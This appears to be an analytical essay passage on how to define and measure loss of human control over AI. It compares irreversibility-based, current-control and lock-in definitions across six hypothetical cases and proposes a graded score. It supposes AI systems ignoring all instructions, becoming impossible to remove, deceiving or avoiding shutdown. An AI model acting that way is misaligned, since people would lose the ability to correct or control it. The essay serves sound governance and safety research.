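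Other definitions require that people have no good way back. The 2025 International AI Safety Report used the wording "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaced it with "extremely costly or impossible". Suppose officials know exactly how to rebuild the welfare office, but the work would take half the national budget. That loss meets the new wording but arguably not the old one, since the path is clear. If a cheap way back exists but nobody has found it, the loss meets only the old wording. The Singapore document also includes cases where people passively give up control.

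*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the 2026 wording and classes gradual disempowerment as a loss that people could reverse, but at extreme cost. For such losses it recommends circuit breakers, automatic shutdowns like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These work when disconnecting the machines ends the trouble, but they would help much less in a country whose households depend on the machines for income. The paper also argues that preparation can make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though still costly, for instance if people keep physical control of power stations. The same AI failure could therefore be irreversible in one country but reversible in a better-prepared one.

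*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a much stricter condition. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. A loss of control that eventually ends does not qualify, however long it lasts.

They also separate how much influence people have now from the chance that they avoid losing it for good. Other definitions combine the two. People under a foreign occupation that is about to end have little influence now but a good chance of regaining it. In the imagined country that signed away the final say over its welfare law, voters still have influence but will almost certainly lose it.

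Their method of adding up the risk also includes losses that happen without a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 30% chance that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent loss, and a 5% chance that people lose their influence permanently without a catastrophe. The total risk is (0.10 × 0.30) + 0.05 = 8%, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

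In the full report behind *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, divide events into three grades instead of setting a single threshold. They drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and rated each on severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A Deviation does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

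*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates each grade as a pair of high or low ratings. Deviation is low on both scales, Strict is high on both, and Bounded is high only on severity. No grade covers a loss that is permanent but does little visible damage, as in the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain. Their method would probably have missed it anyway, because they use economic impact as a proxy for both scales, and a society can grow richer while its people lose influence over how it is run.

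Politicians have started to give reasons for human control too. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives two reasons: AI may soon improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling, and AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

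In the transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham says that people need to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. He also quotes a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which thinks AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee it, though it is "highly uncertain" about this. All of this supports human control as a way to correct mistakes. The appeal to elected governments goes further, because it would still apply if AI made no mistakes, and neither a kind machine nor a human dictator would satisfy it. The word "always" also fits the current-control definition better than the irreversibility-based one, since even a temporary loss of control would break the rule.

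### Safety as the control of irreversibility

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, make irreversibility part of the definition of safety. They argue that societies survive constant errors because no single point of failure can cause irreversible harm. For example, nuclear command systems have procedures to stop one person's mistake from starting a war. AI weakens this protection because organisations can copy it cheaply and have strong incentives to send more and more decisions through the fastest system.

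To track this, Shu and Wei measure the power of each person, institution or AI system by multiplying how often it makes decisions, how much each decision matters on average and in how many places each takes effect. They then multiply the result by the share of its decisions that take effect without outsiders reversing them, which gives a final score. They consider the one with the highest score to be in charge, regardless of who has legal authority.

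They also show how small risks add up. If each action has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *N* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 63% over a million actions and above 99.99% over ten million. A manager who sees only the error rate per action could easily overlook this.

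The 63% depends heavily on the actions failing independently. If one shared flaw made all the actions fail together or not at all, the chance of any loss would be one in a million, but a failure would bring a million losses at once. If exactly one action were bound to fail, and it was equally likely to be any of them, a loss would be certain. In both cases, each action still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the expected number of losses is one.

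The truth probably lies in between, because many offices will use the same few AI models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes each action fail with probability one in 100,000, and that without the flaw it never fails. The average chance of failure per action is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one loss in a million actions falls from 63% to about 10%. If the flaw exists, however, about ten losses will occur. Losses that come together can be harder for a society to recover from than the same number spread out, because no unaffected office is left to help the others. Assuming independence can therefore understate the chance of many losses together, even when it overstates the chance of at least one.

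Shu and Wei also assume that the average risk per action never falls below some fixed level. If AI took ten times as many actions but each was a hundred times safer, the chance of a loss would fall from 63% to about 10%. The formula applies equally to people. Officials who made an irreversible mistake once in every 100,000 actions would almost certainly make at least one over a million actions. The formula therefore supports limiting how many irreversible actions anyone takes, but it doesn't support preferring people to machines.

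In their main theorem, Shu and Wei assume that AI has no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons or large computing centres. They also assume that AI can expand its own powers only at a slow rate that outsiders set and review. They conclude that an institution that humans govern will then always score highest, even if nobody can prove that the AI behaves correctly.

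The assumptions already contain much of that conclusion. If AI may not make irreversible decisions or control critical resources, then people must be doing both. The rest of the conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions. Suppose an AI system makes 50,000 medical appointments a day, each with an impact of 1, and 80% of them stand without anyone stepping in. Its score is 40,000. A parliament that passes one law a day, with an impact of 1,000 in each of ten regions, scores 10,000. By this measure the AI is in charge of the country, although it only makes appointments. The proof avoids such cases by considering only the areas that matter for sovereignty, where the assumptions already reserve the decisions for people. Slow expansion doesn't guarantee human control either, since a system that gains one unit of power a year will have gained 100 after a century unless its reviewers stop it.

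The theorem is more useful as design advice. People can keep AI away from certain kinds of decision without first proving that the AI is safe. Shu and Wei suggest asking, for each new system, which of its actions nobody could undo. They warn that a person who approves machine-made decisions under time pressure isn't really in control. They admit that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model.

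A rule about irreversible decisions can still miss gradual disempowerment, in which each handover may be reversible when someone makes it but the handovers together are not. Shu and Wei describe how organisations weaken their own limits through small, reasonable steps, but their first condition applies only to decisions that are already costly to reverse. Their definition therefore mixes the two main views, because it requires people to have control now, but only over the decisions that would be hardest to undo later.

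### Six cases

The differences between the current-control, irreversibility-based and lock-in views are easier to see when all three judge the same cases.

- **One-week outage.** The AI systems that run a country's public offices ignore all instructions for a week. Engineers then restore control, and no lasting damage occurs.
- **Thirty years without control.** People have no say for thirty years but are certain to regain it, with all their choices still open.
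- **Control without skill.** Voters and ministers keep every legal power, but nobody knows how to write a welfare rule that works or to check one that the AI has written.
- **Benevolent AI.** An AI system governs well and looks after everyone, and nobody can ever remove it.
- **Human autocrat.** One person rules through obedient AI systems, and nobody can ever remove that person.
- **Slow drift.** People still get nearly every change they vote for, but each year it would cost them more to manage without AI.

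The table shows whether the society is misaligned on the current-control and irreversibility-based definitions, and whether lock-in has occurred.

| Case | Current control | Irreversibility | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-week outage | Yes, for a week | No | No |
| Thirty years without control | Yes | No | No |
| Control without skill | Yes | Only if people can't realistically relearn | Unclear |
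| Benevolent AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, for who governs |
| Human autocrat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow drift | Not yet | Not yet | No clear moment |

Neither main definition distinguishes a week's loss of control from thirty years without a say. The current-control definition counts both as misalignment, and the irreversibility-based definition counts neither because both are temporary. Most people would want to separate the two cases. A supporter of the current-control definition could require the loss to last at least, say, a year, but any such limit is somewhat arbitrary. A supporter of the irreversibility-based definition would have to take something other than permanence into account.

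Whether a temporary loss of control leads to lock-in depends on what happens during it. If the AI systems spent their week dividing up the solar system's resources in a way that nobody could later change, the outage would lock in something very important. The irreversibility-based definition would not apply despite this permanent harm, because it covers only cases where people cannot regain their steering capacity, and here they would have full control again by the following Monday.

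When people have control without skill, the AI systems do as they are told, so most official definitions of losing control over AI would not count this as a loss. The current-control definition does, because steering capacity requires that people's changes take effect, and nobody can make sure that they do. Whether the loss is irreversible depends on whether anyone can still teach the skill, which a rehearsed reversal would help to show. Lock-in is harder to judge. If the old rules continue because nobody can replace them, the future may be settled. But if the AI systems keep revising the rules in ways that nobody checks, welfare law could change in almost any direction, so people can lose control of their future without it becoming fixed.

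All three views imply that the benevolent AI would be harmful, but for different reasons. If people under this AI have everything they want and have no desire for a say, their society isn't structurally misaligned.

This is especially awkward for the irreversibility-based definition, under which the society is misaligned even if the AI never makes a mistake that people would need to correct. Supporters of the definition can reply that giving any AI permanent power is reckless. That is a good reply, but it implies that a society can be misaligned because people took a terrible risk, even if no harm follows.

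Someone who objects mainly to lock-in may judge the benevolent AI less harshly than the autocrat. If the AI listened to new moral arguments and changed its policies in response, many questions other than who governs would remain open. An autocrat who never listened to anyone would close off far more.

Whether the autocrat's case counts as AI misalignment depends on whose control matters. Most official definitions concern AI systems outside human control, so they don't cover the autocrat's systems, which obey a human perfectly. Shu and Wei's theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows that a human institution is in charge but not that ordinary people have any say in it. The current-control and irreversibility-based definitions do apply, because steering capacity belongs to people collectively. A sceptic could still say that the fault lies with the autocrat and that "AI misalignment"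 is the wrong name for it. That objection is convincing if the autocrat would have kept power without AI, but much less so if AI soldiers and officials make the rule permanent.

Slow drift is the closest of the six cases to gradual disempowerment, and none of the definitions clearly applies to it in time. People can still steer, so they haven't lost control, temporarily or permanently. The irreversibility-based definition could apply earlier if it covered losses that are certain but haven't happened yet, though someone would have to show that the loss was certain.

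The definition of lock-in is hard to apply to gradual change because it compares the range of likely futures before and after some moment. Suppose the chance that people will still govern themselves in a century falls from 90% to 10% over forty years, by two percentage points a year, so that no single year changes much. Someone could call the whole forty years one lock-in event, but only once the period was nearly over.

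### A graded definition

Since none of these definitions handles all six cases well, it may help to measure misalignment by degrees. A graded definition could combine how much control people lack now with how likely they are to regain it and what that would cost. One simple version is:

score = *L* × [*w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *q*(1 − *c*))]

*L* is the average percentage of steering capacity that people will lack over the next ten years. *q* is the chance that they could regain it. *c* is the reversal cost as a share of the harm that reversal would avert, capped at 1. *w* is the weight given to the loss of control itself, whatever happens later.

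The term *q*(1 − *c*) is the fraction of the loss that people can expect to recover. It equals 1 if recovery is certain and free, and 0 if recovery is impossible or would cost at least as much as the harm it averts, in which case the loss is effectively irreversible.

In the formula, the dispute between the two main definitions is about the value of *w*. If *w* is 1, only present control counts, and the formula is a graded version of the current-control definition. If *w* is 0, only the part of the loss that people can't make good counts, as the irreversibility-based view would suggest. People can't use the formula to decide which view is right, but they can use it to see how much depends on the choice.

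The values of *L*, *q* and *c* in the next table are invented. The last three columns give the scores.

| Case | *L* | *q* | *c* | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-week outage | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Thirty years without control | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Control without skill | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 35 | 47 | 60 |
| Benevolent AI | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
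| Human autocrat | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow drift | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

This is an improvement in some ways. The outage now scores close to zero on every version, with no need for an arbitrary minimum duration, and any positive *w* separates it from the loss of thirty years. Control without skill gets a middling score, which seems right for a serious problem that people could probably fix.

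The weight matters most for the comparison between thirty years without control and control without skill. If four fifths of control's value to people is option value, as in the invented income example earlier, *w* should be roughly 0.2. Thirty years without control would then score 20 and control without skill about 40. Anyone who thinks thirty years with no say is clearly worse has a reason to give present control more weight.

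### Whether the score would warn people in time

Slow drift scores only 9 when *w* is 0.5, lower than every other case except the outage, although it may be the one where a warning would do the most good. The score is low because the formula multiplies everything by the present loss, which is still small. If the reversal cost had been 0.2 ten years earlier and everything else had been the same, the score would have risen only from 8 to 9 while the reversal cost tripled.

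One remedy is to score the future that people can expect if nothing changes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that in twenty years they will have lost all control, with almost no chance of regaining it without unacceptable losses. That future would score about 100, so the drift would score at least 60 today. This gives a much better warning, but it depends almost entirely on the 60% estimate. People who doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen would use a much lower estimate and see no cause for alarm.

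*The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a society as in a related "state of vulnerability" when an AI system has, or could get, enough power and access that one malfunction could realistically cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A similar test for steering would be whether one plausible event, such as a rigged election or a supplier's refusal to cooperate, could make people lose control permanently. The country that signed away the final say over its welfare law would already be vulnerable in this sense. The late stages of a slow drift would probably qualify too, though people might disagree for years about whether they had reached them.

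The Institute for Security and Technology designed its scale to give early warning. Level 0 is normal operation, and Level 1 means signs of trouble have appeared only in research or controlled tests. The levels then rise as incidents become more common in real use, up to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Starting with laboratory evidence is sensible because it gives people time to respond. But the scale's seven signs, which include deception and efforts to avoid shutdown, are all faults in AI systems. In the slow drift, the systems could be honest and obedient throughout, so the scale would stay at Level 0 even as the last caseworkers retired.

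### Whether two assessors would agree

Suppose two experts assess the same ministry, and both set *w* at 0.5. The first estimates that people have lost 30% of their steering capacity, have an 80% chance of regaining it and would bear a fifth of the harm in doing so, which gives a score of about 20. The second estimates a 50% loss, a 40% chance of regaining it and three fifths of the harm, which gives 46. With the same estimates, the scores would be about 11 and 50 if the first expert cared only about permanence and the second only about present control.

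A rehearsal could narrow part of this gap by giving both experts the same facts about how long reversal takes and what it costs. Steering capacity is harder to measure, because there is no agreed way to compare a lost say over welfare with a lost say over defence. Sienicki and Sienicki use a similar scale from 0 to 1 for human influence and say they haven't calibrated it. Stix and colleagues call their scales arbitrary and the boundaries between their grades inexact. Measurement can't settle *w*, because it depends on what people value.

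Assessors should therefore publish their estimates of *L*, *q* and *c* separately and treat the combined score as a rough summary. Readers could then apply their own *w*, see whether two experts disagree about the facts or about what matters, and notice a rising reversal cost while the combined score is still low.

Even the separate numbers can be misleading. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a successful policy can lower the chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 possible catastrophes, all equally likely, and people would recover from 80 of them. A new safety rule prevents 60 of those 80. People would now recover from only 20 of the remaining 40, so their chance of recovery after a catastrophe has dropped from 80% to 50%. Anyone who judged the rule by that rate alone would reject it, even though it has made people safer.

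### What the score leaves out

The graded definition doesn't count lock-in by people who have full control. When voters fairly decide that only relatives may ever count as carers, *L* is still close to zero on the day of the vote, so the score is too. The score will rise only if later voters want to change the rule and can't. Someone who objects to fixing the future too early would need a separate measure of how many important questions a society has permanently settled and how much it knew when it settled them.

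An average can also hide who has lost control. If nine tenths of a country's people steer it well and the rest have no say, *L* might be 10, the same as in a slow drift that affects everyone equally, even though the excluded tenth may have lost everything that makes control worth having. Assessors could report *L* separately for different groups, which would also show when an autocrat had kept control while everyone else lost it.

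The score also misses people who could still steer but no longer want to, even when something is going badly wrong. It doesn't measure what people do with control or what happens to them without it. A majority that uses its power to persecute a minority might score close to zero. The benevolent AI and the human autocrat both score 100 on every version, although people may live well under the AI and in fear under the autocrat. Adding Apollo's severity scale would separate these two if severity covered more than economic damage. But the benevolent AI would then score low on severity and high on persistence, the only combination Apollo doesn't grade. To grade it, people would have to decide how bad it is to lose control permanently when nothing else goes wrong.
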